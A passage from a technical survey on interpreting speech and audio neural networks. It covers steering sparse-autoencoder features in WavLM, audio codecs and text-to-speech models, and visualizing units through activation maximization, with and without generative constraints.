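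Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, split WavLM's activations into a part that varies from frame to frame and a part that stays fixed for each speaker. Each part had a direction that controlled pitch. The speaker direction moved average pitch between 100 and 250 Hz and also changed whether the voice sounded male or female. The frame-by-frame direction moved it between 100 and 300 Hz without that change, and the result sounded like a different way of speaking. Using both gave a range of 70 to 340 Hz. A researcher who found only one of these directions might call it "the pitch feature", although the two change the voice differently.

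The frame-by-frame direction also made the vocoder fail on an utterance by a low-pitched speaker. Lowering the direction by more than five standard deviations made the measured pitch suddenly rise again, because the activations were so unlike real ones that the vocoder added heavy noise. Someone who tried only that setting might conclude that lowering the direction raises pitch. Large edits to the other properties caused similar noise. Plotting the effect over a range of strengths exposes the problem, since a direction that lowers pitch at small strengths and raises it at large ones has probably pushed the vocoder beyond what it learned.

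### Audio codecs

A codec doesn't need a separately trained vocoder, because its encoder and decoder are trained together. Edited activations can still be unlike any the decoder received in training.

Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the codecs EnCodec and WavTokenizer and on the autoencoder inside the song generator DiffRhythm. They used 31 hours of music, including Bach chorales, pop singing and drums. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the SAE's features which of 66 notes each frame contained. Its accuracy was 75% to 87%, depending on the model and the SAE, compared with about 1.5% for random guessing. Loudness and brightness, each divided into 20 levels, were harder to predict, with accuracies of 17% to 63%.

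To push a recording towards a note, Paek and colleagues added a multiple of the classifier's weights for that note to the SAE's activations, so the edit combined many features. In their example, a chorale passed through EnCodec, spectrograms showed the pitch moving towards the C above middle C as the strength increased from 1 to 30. Separate edits made the music quieter or brighter. Other properties seemed mostly unaffected. Readers can hear the effect in the audio online, but Paek and colleagues report no listening test or measure of lost quality, so we don't know how large the effect usually is or how much the edits degrade the sound.

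*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* has better measurements. Researchers at the University of Southern California trained SAEs on five codecs and looked for features that were active more often for one group of speakers than another, such as women versus men, or people under 30 versus people over 60. They chose 30 features for each group. To make a woman's voice sound male, they set the "female" features to −α and the "male" features to +α wherever those features were already active. Setting α to 0 removes both sets.

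Classifiers then predicted gender, age and accent from the decoded speech. For female speakers, the average predicted probability of being female started at about 95%, fell sharply in all five codecs at α = 0, and approached zero as α increased. The opposite edit raised this probability for male speakers to nearly 100% at α = 20 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen3-TTS tokenizer, but worked less well in DAC and EnCodec. Editing 30 random features in Mimi instead barely changed the gender prediction. Age edits were less reliable. For young speakers, predicted age rose most in SpeechTokenizer, reaching 52, while in EnCodec it never exceeded the age predicted from the unedited SAE reconstruction. Accents also shifted, but increasing α often did not shift them further.

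These classifiers also respond to the codec's effect on the sound. Passing recordings of young speakers through EnCodec, with no SAE and no edit, raised their average predicted age from 27.8 to 36.7. A shift of a few years after an edit could therefore come from damaged sound rather than an older-sounding voice, which is why the comparison with an unedited reconstruction matters. Edits also usually caused more speech recognition errors, and they lowered an automatic quality score. The amount of damage varied between codecs. Some gender edits shifted the voice about equally in Mimi and Qwen3-TTS's tokenizer but degraded the sound less in Mimi.

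An earlier paper with the same main title may explain the weak results in EnCodec and DAC. It used SAE features to classify American and British accents, but produced no audio. In EnCodec and DAC, most of the accent information was in how strongly the features were active, while in Mimi and SpeechTokenizer it was in which features were active. Setting every chosen feature to the same value α erases differences in strength, so this kind of edit may suit Mimi better than EnCodec.

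### Text-to-speech models

Recent text-to-speech systems use a language model to generate speech tokens, which are codes that each stand for a short stretch of sound. Other networks then turn the tokens into a waveform. Researchers edit features inside the language model while it generates. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an edit can change the timing of the whole sentence, and subtracting the edited waveform from the original would be meaningless. These features are part of how a model produces speech, and an encoder such as Whisper may represent the same property differently.

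The CosyVoice3 study, *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, edited three features in layer 20, using 40 voices and 10 texts. The effects were large:

| Feature | Measurement | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter, from a detector | 0.015 | 0.791 at +60 |
| Speaker's gender | Probability that the voice is male, from a classifier | 0.629 | 0.944 at −50, 0.063 at +50 |
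| Speech rate | Seconds of voiced speech | 3.96 | 10.57 at −50, 2.75 at +50 |

A strength of +60 means adding 60 times the feature's usual activation scale at every speech token, which is far more than occurs in ordinary speech. According to *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, the edits left the words intact. The three features are selected examples, so we don't know how many of the SAE's 16,384 features would have such a clear effect.

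The feature labels are less certain. The researchers gave the language model Gemini the five strongest examples of each feature and asked for a one-sentence label. Gemini then rated how well other examples matched the label. The score is the probability that an example on which the feature is active gets a higher rating than an example from another feature, so guessing gives 0.5. Features active mostly on text scored 0.921, those active on speech 0.653, and mixed ones 0.558. Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, so if it made the same mistake in both steps, the score would be too high.

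Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, had people check such labels. Their pipeline, which also used Gemini, approved the labels of 92 of 500 SAE features in Qwen3-TTS. Paid online workers then judged whether clips matched the labels of 50 approved and 50 rejected features. They were right 64.4% of the time for approved labels and 51.0% for rejected ones, where guessing would give 50%. Even the approved labels were hard to apply. Of the 92, 72 described a type of voice, such as a male narrator, and few listeners would agree exactly on what counts as one.

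Listeners can hear an edit without a label for the feature, so editing can partly get around this problem. The best evidence that people notice the changes comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies IndexTTS2, which can speak the same text in the same voice with different emotions. For each emotion, it ranks SAE features by how many more sentences they were active in for that emotion than for neutral speech. The top six for anger were active in every angry sentence and no neutral one.

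Adding one such feature raised the average pitch from 168 to 191 Hz, a little over two semitones, and made the speech about 1.3 decibels louder, without significantly changing the length of the sentences. Negative amounts of a selected feature made the voice duller and positive amounts made it brighter. A single feature gives a modest change, which a listener might describe as "higher and livelier" more readily than as an emotion. Du and colleagues note that one feature was enough to move speech steadily towards happiness, while anger and sadness needed several.

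They then added six features at once and asked 20 people to rate the results from 0 to 5, without telling them which method produced each clip. The match to the intended emotion averaged 3.22, against 1.82 for six random features, and naturalness was 3.49, against 3.22. A dense direction, the average difference between emotional and neutral activations, scored nearly as high as the six features, at 3.10 for emotion and 3.38 for naturalness. The test didn't include unedited speech, so it doesn't show how much the edits reduced naturalness.

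Other measures give some idea of the edits' side effects. When Whisper large-v3 transcribed the edited speech, it got 0.3% of words wrong for anger, 2.2% for happiness and 1.5% for sadness. In an automatic comparison of voices, the sadness edit made the speaker less recognizable than random edits did (a similarity of 0.481 against 0.637), although changes in pitch and pace also lower that score. Du and colleagues also used an automatic measure of emotion, which gave almost the same score to the anger edit (0.912) and the random one (0.892), even though human listeners heard a large difference between the chosen features and random ones. Studies that rely only on such measures could therefore miss a clear effect or overstate a slight one.

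The size of the dictionary also affects what a listener hears. When Du and colleagues trained an SAE with 10,240 features instead of 4,096, its reconstruction was more accurate, but the emotions were spread over more features, each harder to interpret. A feature that makes speech sound angry in one SAE may have no single counterpart in a larger SAE trained on the same layer.

Diwan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, editing 55 properties in six text-to-speech models. For each property, they compared the two SAE features that best predicted it with principal components, random directions and differences of averages like those in Choi and colleagues' study. They added each direction to the layer's original activations, which kept the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Random directions had almost no effect. The SAE features worked well for loudness, pitch, background noise and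 the balance of high and low frequencies, but changed accent and emotion scores only a little. In one model, Higgs TTS 3, the SAE edits badly damaged the speech.

Differences of averages did as well as the SAE features in Qwen3-TTS and the two Fish models, with fewer side effects on other properties and a smaller drop in an automatic quality score. An SAE is therefore useful for finding properties nobody had thought to label, but it isn't needed to hear a property one can already label. Part of the drop in the quality score was intended, since an edit that adds background noise should lower it.

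A feature that predicts a property well doesn't necessarily control it. Across the 55 properties, the correlation between how well features predicted a property and how well they controlled it was only about 0.2 in Qwen3-TTS and close to zero in the Fish models. At one layer, two features predicted the length of an utterance well, but adding them barely changed it. Diwan and colleagues also found that the effect of a constant edit could build up over time. Pitch, for example, kept rising through the sentence, so they reduced the edit steadily to zero over the expected length of the speech. Otherwise, a listener might name the feature "rising pitch" when it only makes each moment slightly higher than the last.

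### Why Whisper is harder

Whisper's own decoder produces text, so editing a feature changes the transcript, as in Sadov's tests with commas and "th", but produces no sound. Hearing the effect requires a separate decoder trained to turn Whisper's activations into sound, like the one Choi and colleagues trained for WavLM. This is mathematically possible, but sound quality is a practical obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' test, speech generated from the last layer of the ordinary Whisper encoder scored close to the bottom of the PESQ scale, and a subtle change caused by one feature could be lost in audio that rough. Removing parts of the encoder improves the sound, but it also changes the activations on which the features were defined.

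We also have to choose which layer to decode. If we edit a feature in the third layer and decode that layer directly, we hear how a decoder trained on the third layer renders the direction. If we let the edit pass through the remaining layers and decode the last one, we hear the edit after Whisper has processed it, including any compensation or loss. A feature could be clearly audible in the first version and inaudible in the second.

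As with filtered recordings, running the edited sound back through Whisper would show whether the edit reached the audio. If we raised an activation from 2 to 6 and the new recording gives 2.1, the decoder did not carry the change into the sound, and a listener who hears no difference has learned nothing about the feature.

Diwan and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used features to steer a vocoder, one by Paek and colleagues on codecs and one by Janse van Rensburg and colleagues on WavLM. They also mention that Aparin and colleagues, whose SAEs cover Whisper, made edits that reduced transcription errors. Diwan and colleagues list no study that resynthesized a single Whisper SAE feature as sound, but their overview is brief and may have missed one.

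## Sounds optimized freely to drive the model

Scaling a feature alters existing speech. Activation maximization, which Erhan and colleagues introduced for images, instead starts from random numbers and changes them step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly. It needs no decoder trained on speech, so a recognizable "sh" in the result would have to come from the encoder. Without further constraints, though, the search usually produces noise.

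### The search

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit the recordings. Activation maximization freezes the weights and adjusts the input. If h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on input x, each step computes

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α∇h(xₙ)

The gradient ∇h(xₙ) has one entry for each number in the input, and α is the step size. With α = 10, a spectrogram cell with a gradient of 0.01 goes up by 0.1, and one with a gradient of −0.02 goes down by 0.2. The search can stop at a chosen activation or after a set number of steps, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the image work. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, so different random starts can end in different sounds.

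We also have to choose what h measures. A unit in Whisper has 1,500 activations, one per frame. Maximizing the activation at frame 75 should produce a sound about 1.5 seconds into the input. Maximizing the average over all frames should produce a sound that keeps the unit active throughout, perhaps a stream of "p"s for a unit that responds to "p". We can also maximize an output, such as a word in the transcript. *Feature Visualization* warns that the easiest way to raise an output's probability is often to make the alternatives less likely. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by instead maximizing the score that the network converts into a probability.

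For HuBERT and WavLM, the search adjusts the waveform. For Whisper, we can either adjust the spectrogram and convert it to audio afterwards, or backpropagate through the log-mel calculation and adjust the waveform itself. If we adjust the spectrogram, the converted audio only approximates what the search found and may no longer drive the unit.

Optimizing the waveform directly always yields a real sound, but nothing keeps that sound close to speech. Huang and Toda (2026) used this approach in *Attacking UTMOS* on a network that predicts how listeners would rate speech from 1 to 5. They started from clean utterances and searched for versions that differed from the original but kept its predicted rating. In one run, the first step buried the speech in strong white noise, and the predicted rating fell sharply. Later steps made tiny adjustments to the noise until the rating was high again, although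 PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality, stayed low. The search rewarded distance from the original, which ordinary activation maximization doesn't, and this partly explains the burst of noise. The recovery of the rating is more informative about the network, because it shows that the network can rate a badly degraded sound as good speech.

### Why noise wins

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation, based on a unit that just adds up its inputs:

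h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The gradient of this unit is its list of weights. One second of Whisper's input has 100 time steps and 80 bands, or 8,000 cells. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the search raises each cell by 0.1 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.1 where the weight is negative. Each cell then adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the unit's output, and together they add 8.

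A person might recognize a change to a patch 20 bands high and 10 steps wide, which contains 200 cells and covers a tenth of a second, about the length of a phoneme. If all 200 cells have positive weights and we raise each by 1, the activation goes up by 200 × 0.01 = 2, a quarter of the increase from the faint speckle.

Limiting the overall magnitude of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did, doesn't help. The patch has a magnitude of √200, about 14.1, while the speckle has a magnitude of only √(8,000 × 0.01), about 8.9. Scaling the speckle up to the patch's magnitude increases each nudge to 0.158 and the total to 12.6.

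The speckle is far from random, however. If we chose the direction of each nudge by tossing a coin, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the activation would typically change by about 0.09. The two kinds of speckle would probably sound like the same hiss, but the optimized one changes the activation about ninety times as much. The search result accurately shows this unit's weights, which happen to have no recognizable pattern.

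Optimization can give a readable pattern for a unit that depends on a few cells, but thousands of weak connections can hide the pattern. Suppose the weights are 0.1 inside the patch and 0.01 in magnitude everywhere else. Among inputs of a fixed magnitude, the one that activates the unit most is proportional to the weights, so the patch gets 72% of the energy and stands out clearly.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The most damaging small change to a digit followed the pattern of signs of the classifier's weights. Changing the digits this way raised the error rate to 99%, yet a person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

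### Where the linear unit stops being a guide

A unit deep in Whisper is a nonlinear function of the spectrogram, so its gradient is accurate only for very small changes. Because of the GELU functions and attention, the gradient also changes after each step. In the example, the real activation could be far from the predicted 8.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters for image networks. Their networks set negative values to zero, so each one is exactly linear within small regions of its input, and their algorithm finds every boundary between these regions along a straight line. The networks were markedly non-linear even close to ordinary test images, and more so in the directions that fool the network than in random ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore rejected a core assumption of the linear explanation. *Verifying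 the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that some linear classifiers don't suffer from adversarial examples at all. The calculation above still explains how thousands of small changes can outweigh a phoneme, but it doesn't show how much of the noise from a deep network arises this way.

The network's design can also add noise. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the fine-grained patterns in optimized images to convolutions that skip positions, because these make the gradient stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours. Whisper's second convolution skips positions too, so every other time step contributes to two outputs and the steps in between contribute to one. An optimized spectrogram may well ripple from one 10-millisecond column to the next because of this arithmetic rather than any property of speech.

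Some of the noise could also be meaningful. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* describes work in which a classifier trained only on adversarial examples still learned to separate the categories. On this account, the examples contain patterns that help with recognition but that people don't notice. If the same holds for speech encoders, an optimized hiss might contain information about a feature in a form that people can't hear.

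### Pictures from sound networks

Researchers tried free optimization on audio networks before Whisper existed. In *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection*, Çakır, Parascandolo and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect events such as barking dogs, gunshots and rain in recordings where several sounds overlap. To see what the convolutional units responded to, they optimized random spectrograms with 100 gradient updates for each unit. They showed a few of the resulting patterns and concluded that the filters had specialized, and that deeper ones seemed to respond to more complex patterns.

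The pictures support the first conclusion better than the second. A person can read simple shapes in a spectrogram, such as a horizontal stripe for a steady tone or a vertical one for a click. But some of the growth in complexity comes from the network's design, because deeper units have room for more complicated patterns even before training. A first-layer unit covers 5 of the 40 frequency bands and 5 time steps, a second-layer unit covers 29 bands and 9 steps, and a third-layer unit covers all 40 bands and 13 steps. An untrained network would therefore have been a useful comparison. Çakır and colleagues also didn't turn the patterns into audio, and nobody could tell from the pictures whether a third-layer pattern resembled a bark or whether any real sound had that spectrogram.

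Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, repeated the exercise on a network that predicts letters from speech, with a weak penalty on large values. They found a unit in the first layer that responded to energy shifting towards higher frequencies, and one in the second that combined several changes in frequency. The patterns for the eighth layer and for the output letter "a" didn't look like spectrograms. Krug and Stober think that a deep unit responds to too many patterns for one optimal input to look natural. The letter "a" sounds different in "cat", "cake" and "father", and an input that raises the score for all three sounds may not resemble any of them. This also fits the linear example, since the early units depend on few cells and the output unit depends on up to 206 time steps of 128 bands.

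The 2019 study *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* tested whether sounds optimized for one classifier would also work on another. It optimized spectrograms from random noise towards each of 35 spoken commands, with 10,000 attempts per command. The classifier used in the optimization classified 96.8% of the results as the intended word. A second classifier with the same design, trained the same way on the same recordings, did so for only 7.6%, compared with about 3% by chance. Listeners rated nearly all of the sounds as close to completely unclear speech. So most of what the search found was specific to the first classifier's weights.

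This does not necessarily conflict with the well-known finding that one adversarial image often fools several networks. That research counts an image as a success if the second network gives any wrong answer, whereas here the second classifier had to choose one particular word out of 35.

### A red apple on a wooden table

Park (2025), in *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces*, freely optimized an input to Whisper large-v3. The input began as random values in a full 30-second spectrogram of 128 bands by 3,000 time steps, or 384,000 cells. Park froze Whisper's weights and adjusted the cells to make the transcript "A red apple on a wooden table" as likely as possible.

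At first, Whisper transcribed the random input as "you". By step 1,500 the transcript contained "red apple on a wooden table", but it was 62 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. At step 3,000 Whisper produced the exact sentence, in 8 tokens. Park converted the spectrograms to audio with Griffin-Lim, and the waveforms looked like chaotic noise throughout.

Park also measured quality with PESQ for three other kinds of target sentence. The scores ranged from 1.02 to 1.11, near the bottom of the scale. They are hard to interpret because the pure noise used as input at step 0 already scored between 1.02 and 1.06, and Park stopped measuring at step 1,000. The paper also doesn't identify the reference recording used for the comparison. PESQ distinguishes poorly between bad sounds. In Huang and Toda's tests, clean speech with some added noise scored only 1.32, yet listeners rated it 2.01 out of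 5, well above the minimum. The audio was therefore bad, but PESQ couldn't show whether it contained a faint trace of speech.

Park's experiment shows that some of the spectrograms Whisper transcribes as this sentence are noise, and that a free search finds those. Park's conclusion that Whisper completely lacks the ability to generate coherent audio goes further than this result supports. Zhang and colleagues showed, by building a codec on Whisper's encoder, that Whisper's activations on real speech contain the sounds of words.

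The result also depends on the target. Park optimized the text that comes out of Whisper's decoder, which has learned which words tend to follow each other. After "a red apple on a wooden", little evidence from the audio is enough to produce "table". The search could also succeed partly by making other words less likely, a problem that *Feature Visualization* describes. Neither shortcut exists for a hidden unit in the encoder, so we can't infer from Park's result what optimizing a sound for, say, the "m" unit in Whisper Tiny would produce. Krug and Stober's results suggest readable patterns in early layers and noise in deep ones, but their recognizer is a much simpler network.

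Park also did not constrain the spectrogram to stay close to natural sound, although image researchers had long found such constraints necessary. The result is therefore a baseline for free optimization and is little evidence of what a constrained search could get from Whisper.

Griffin-Lim makes the audio even harder to judge, because some of the noise may come from converting the spectrograms to sound. Park ran the optimized spectrograms through Whisper but doesn't report doing the same with the finished audio, so we don't know whether Whisper would transcribe that audio as the sentence. Optimized audio can mislead speech recognizers in general, which makes it a security concern, but these files would have to be transcribed again to find out whether they do. Optimizing the waveform directly would avoid the conversion.

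## Sounds optimized under constraints or with a generative model

Free optimization tends to end in noise because thousands of tiny changes to the input can drive a unit harder than one recognizable sound can. Researchers on image networks responded by making the noise less profitable for the search. One way is to subtract a penalty and maximize

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, R(x) is large for unnatural inputs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Other methods change how the program builds the input, or disturb the input before each step. The strongest constraint restricts the search to the outputs of a generative model. All of these carry over to audio, though few people have tried them there.

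### What each constraint suppresses

In the earlier example of a linear unit, a speckle of ±0.1 in each of 8,000 spectrogram cells added 8 to the activation, while raising each cell by 1 in a phoneme-sized patch of 200 cells added only 2. A smoothness penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring cells. If the signs of the unit's weights vary at random, about half of the speckle's 15,820 pairs of neighbours differ, each by 0.2, giving a sum of about 1,582. The patch differs from its surroundings only along its edge, giving a sum of 60. With the penalty weighted by λ = 0.01, the speckle scores 8 − 15.8 = −7.8 and the patch scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the search now selects the patch over the speckle.

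*SALVE* (2025) visualizes the SAE features of an image network using a smoothness penalty and a penalty on large pixel values. The same approach would work for SAE features of a speech encoder, but the smoothness term would also penalize abrupt changes that belong in the sound, such as the start of a "p".

Small random time shifts before each step suppress patterns that work only in one exact position. If we move the speckle by one 10-millisecond column, its signs no longer match the unit's weights, and its effect drops from 8 to around 0.09. The same shift reduces the patch's effect only from 2 to about 1.8, because the patch is ten columns wide. In a waveform, a shift of half a millisecond turns a 1,000 Hz wave upside down but moves a 100 Hz wave by only a twentieth of its cycle, so random shifts prevent the optimized sound from depending on the exact phase of high frequencies.

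The shift has to be shorter than the sound we hope to hear. *Text2FX* (2024), which searches for audio effect settings that match a text description, shifts the recording by up to 1.5 seconds at each step. This keeps the search from relying on one passage, since the goal is a general quality such as distortion. A shift that long would be useless for a unit that we want to activate at a single frame.

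Added noise, by contrast, does not reduce the advantage of speckle for a unit that only sums its inputs, because the noise averages out to zero. It helps with deep units, whose activation can have narrow peaks, because it makes the search favour broad ones. If the activation forms a bell-shaped peak with height 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the average activation at the top to 0.32. For a peak ten times as wide, the average only falls to 0.96.

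A program can also optimize frequency coefficients, which give the strength and phase of each frequency, and multiply each one by the reciprocal of its frequency before converting them to a waveform. The random starting sound is then 20 times weaker at 4,000 Hz than at 200 Hz. For the same gradient, a plain gradient step changes the 4,000 Hz part 400 times less than the 200 Hz part, because the factor of 20 applies once to the gradient and again to the update, so high-pitched hiss builds up slowly. According to *Feature Visualization*, a scaling like this resists high frequencies but still lets them form when the gradient consistently favors them. Much of the energy of an "s" is above 4,000 Hz, so a short search for an "s" unit might give a dull sound only because it stopped too early.

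Optimizing an input to activate one unit often activates others. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* gives the example of an image optimized for the antelope "hartebeest", which is likely to activate the "impala" output too. A sound optimized for a "p" unit might likewise activate the units for "t" and "k". Penalizing the activation of neighbouring units removes what the units have in common, including any response to loudness alone. The resulting sound may exaggerate the difference between "p" and "t" and so sound less like a "p" than an ordinary "p" does.

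Finally, the search can target one frame and penalize sound everywhere else. Without this penalty, attention would let the search use the whole recording, and a listener wouldn't know which moment mattered. However, the penalty also discourages earlier sounds that some features need, such as an "n" before the target frame for a feature that represents "the last sound was nasal".

### Feature audiation on wav2vec 2.0

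A blog post from July 2021, *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), combines most of these constraints. It applies them to the base version of wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that learned from 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech. The program produces each input in four steps:

1. It draws random frequency coefficients from a normal distribution.
2. It multiplies each coefficient by the reciprocal of its frequency.
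3. It applies an inverse Fourier transform to get a waveform.
4. It shifts the waveform slightly in time and adds random noise to each sample.

"Unit audiation" searches for a sound that maximizes one unit's activation at one moment, while discouraging activation in its neighbours and sound at other times. "Channel audiation" maximizes the same unit's activation across all frames.

The blogger thought the sounds for units in the early transformer layers were faintly speech-like, and guessed that these units might represent phonemes or aspects of them. The post also includes samples from the later half of the 12 layers but doesn't describe them. Channel audiation produced chaotic sounds with some repeating elements, and the blogger found their human quality eerie or comical.

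These impressions come from only one listener, who knew that the network had learned from speech. The blogger did not report how strongly the sounds activated the units, and listed retrieving real recordings for comparison as a next step. Still, the four steps contain no information about speech, and dividing by frequency turns the random start into a low rumble without vowels or consonants. Any speech-like quality must therefore have come from wav2vec 2.0 or from the listener's expectations. This makes these rough sounds better evidence than a clear word from a speech generator would be.

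The choice of unit may also have made the sounds less clear. The post describes a unit as one entry in the 768-number vectors the encoder produces. If these entries are coordinates of the residual stream, there is little reason to expect each one to represent a single kind of sound. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with feed-forward units or SAE features.

### Searching a generator's code

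A generator G turns a short list of numbers z, its latent code, into a sound or an image. Activation maximization can then search for a code instead of an input:

the z that maximizes a(G(z)) − λ · R(z)

The gradient passes back through the encoder and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Speckle is hard to produce this way. If a generator turns a code of 128 numbers into a spectrogram of 9,200 cells, its output can change in at most 128 independent directions near any given code. A random speckle pattern typically has only √(128/9,200), or about 12%, of its length along those directions.

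*GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (Mishra, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a network that detects singing. The detector takes a mel spectrogram of 1.6 seconds of music, 115 time steps by 80 bands, and outputs the probability that someone is singing at the centre of the excerpt. It was trained on 61 French pop songs with labelled vocals. The generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce examples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Mishra and colleagues trained it on pop songs from another collection, using codes of 128 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution as input.

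When they maximized the probability of singing, it reached 0 or 1 after a few steps and the gradient nearly vanished, so they optimized the value that the network converts into the probability. They also had to choose a step size, a number of steps and a weight λ for the penalty on unlikely codes. Judging every combination by eye or ear would have taken too long. They tried 27 combinations with 50 random codes each and compared the resulting activations with those of the 50 training excerpts that activated the output most:

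D = (μᵣ − μ_g)² + vᵣ + v_g − 2√(vᵣ · v_g)

where μᵣ and vᵣ are the mean and variance for the real excerpts and μ_g and v_g are those for the generated ones. If the real excerpts averaged 6 with a variance of 1 and the generated ones averaged 10 with a variance of 4, D would be 16 + 1 + 4 − 4 = 17. A low D means that the generated sounds activate the unit about as strongly, and with about as much variety, as the best real ones.

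| Setting | Step size | Steps | λ | D | Resulting spectrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 100 | 0.001 | 1.7 | Small changes to the starting sound, realistic |
| Median | 0.01 | 500 | 0.01 | 35.9 | More harmonic and high-frequency energy, slightly unrealistic |
| Worst | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,557.7 | Nearly empty, with peaks about ten times those of real music |

A generator keeps the output realistic only while the search stays near codes like those used in training. The worst setting gave activations of up to 78, but its output was unrealistic. The search used the Adam algorithm, which moves each number in the code by roughly the step size at most. In the best setting, each number could therefore move by about 1, which is one standard deviation of the training codes. In the worst, it could move by about 100, far from any code that the generator had learned to turn into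 music.

With the best setting, Mishra and colleagues maximized and minimized the output from the same four starting codes. The starting sounds had activations from −3.47 to 1.55. Maximizing raised them to between 2.96 and 6.1, a singing probability of at least 95%, and minimizing lowered them all below −6.2, a probability of about 0.2%. The maximized spectrograms had more harmonics, few drum hits and little energy below the range of the voice. The minimized ones had more bass and stronger drum hits. Initial listening tests on audio converted from the spectrograms were consistent with these differences, but the researchers left a larger test for later.

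The output unit was a sensible choice for a first test because its meaning was already known. D compares only activations, so an unconstrained search that stopped when the activation reached 6 could score well with pure noise. The selection procedure keeps the search from overshooting, and the generator makes the output resemble music.

### Spoken commands with and without a decoder

The same year, *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* compared the free search described earlier with a search through a generator, on the same classifier of 35 spoken commands. Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the same collection of commands to compress a spectrogram into a short code and rebuild it. They then used its decoder as the generator, connecting it to the classifier and optimizing the code.

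| | Free search | Search through the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier gives the intended word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Second classifier gives the intended word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words with an average clarity rating above 1.5 out of 5 | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |

The spectrograms from the free search had seemingly random dots, while those from the decoder had horizontal stripes like the resonances of a voice. After converting both to audio with WaveNet, the researchers paid online workers to rate their clarity. A rating of 1 meant completely unclear speech, and 2 or more should have meant that some speech was audible, so an average of 1.5 is a low threshold. Raters also saw the intended word before they listened, so the ratings don't show how many of the words a person could have identified by listening alone. WaveNet also limited the quality, since even real recordings converted this way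 got only about 4.

The decoder can also make speech worse. When the search started from a real recording, the results averaged 3.58 without the decoder and 2.97 with it, because the decoder smooths whatever passes through it. It also failed for some words, with the second classifier often labeling sounds optimized for "up", "tree" and "go" as other commands.

The jump from 7.6% to 67.5% shows that the decoder's sounds resemble the words in the collection, which both classifiers had learned to recognize. The sounds are useful as typical examples of a word, but less so for finding out what is peculiar to the first classifier, because the decoder may have removed the patterns that someone debugging the classifier should know about.

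The researchers also optimized the codes of misclassified recordings towards the correct word. Codes for the same word moved in the same direction for different speakers, and the researchers concluded that speaker differences had contributed strongly to the errors. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the codes, which can distort distances, so it supports this conclusion only weakly.

*AM with GAN for melspectrogram*, a code repository, applies a similar search to classifiers of emotion in speech. Its companion page, *Results*, has playable clips optimized to sound neutral, sad, angry or happy, for three classifiers that take spectrograms and two that take raw audio. The clips are useful to compare by ear, because if two classifiers share a generator and a starting code, any difference between their clips comes from the classifiers. The page has no listener ratings.

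### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, produce much better audio than GANs and small autoencoders. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a diffusion or text-to-audio model to maximize a unit's activation in a speech encoder. The nearest work decodes whole layers, as Glytsos and McFee did for music with Stable Audio Open. *Exploring Representation Autoencoders for Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) rebuilds general audio from the activations of two frozen encoders, BEATs and MATPAC++. Its diffusion decoder outputs the full Fourier transform, including phase, so it needs no vocoder. The paper also trains a text-to-audio model that generates the encoders' activations. Such a model could help with feature editing because it has learned which activations occur together in real sound.

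*DITTO* (2024) controls a music diffusion model by optimizing its starting noise, x_T. It computes a measurement f(x₀) of the finished output x₀, compares it with a target and backpropagates the error through all the sampling steps to x_T. In one application, f extracts the loudness curve of the music. To find out what Whisper's "m" unit responds to, we could use the same method and let f be the log-mel calculation followed by Whisper's encoder up to that unit. We would have to replace the music model with one that can produce speech, but neither network would need retraining.

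Another option is to steer the model while it generates. *Melody Guidance for Audio Diffusion Models Without Retraining* (2026) describes a method that estimates the finished sound at each step, checks how well it meets a condition and adjusts the next step accordingly. Many audio models work on compressed codes, so the gradient for this adjustment has to pass through the decoder that turns the codes into a waveform. According to the paper, this can be unstable.

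The generator's training data limits what the search can find. *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization* describes this problem for image GANs. If the GAN's training data has no images of the target class, the search tends to return whichever class in that data activates the target unit most. Stable Audio Open was trained on instrumental music and sound effects, so a search for sounds that activate a "th" unit might return a cymbal or escaping steam. A generator trained only on speech could make a siren detector look like a detector of wailing voices.

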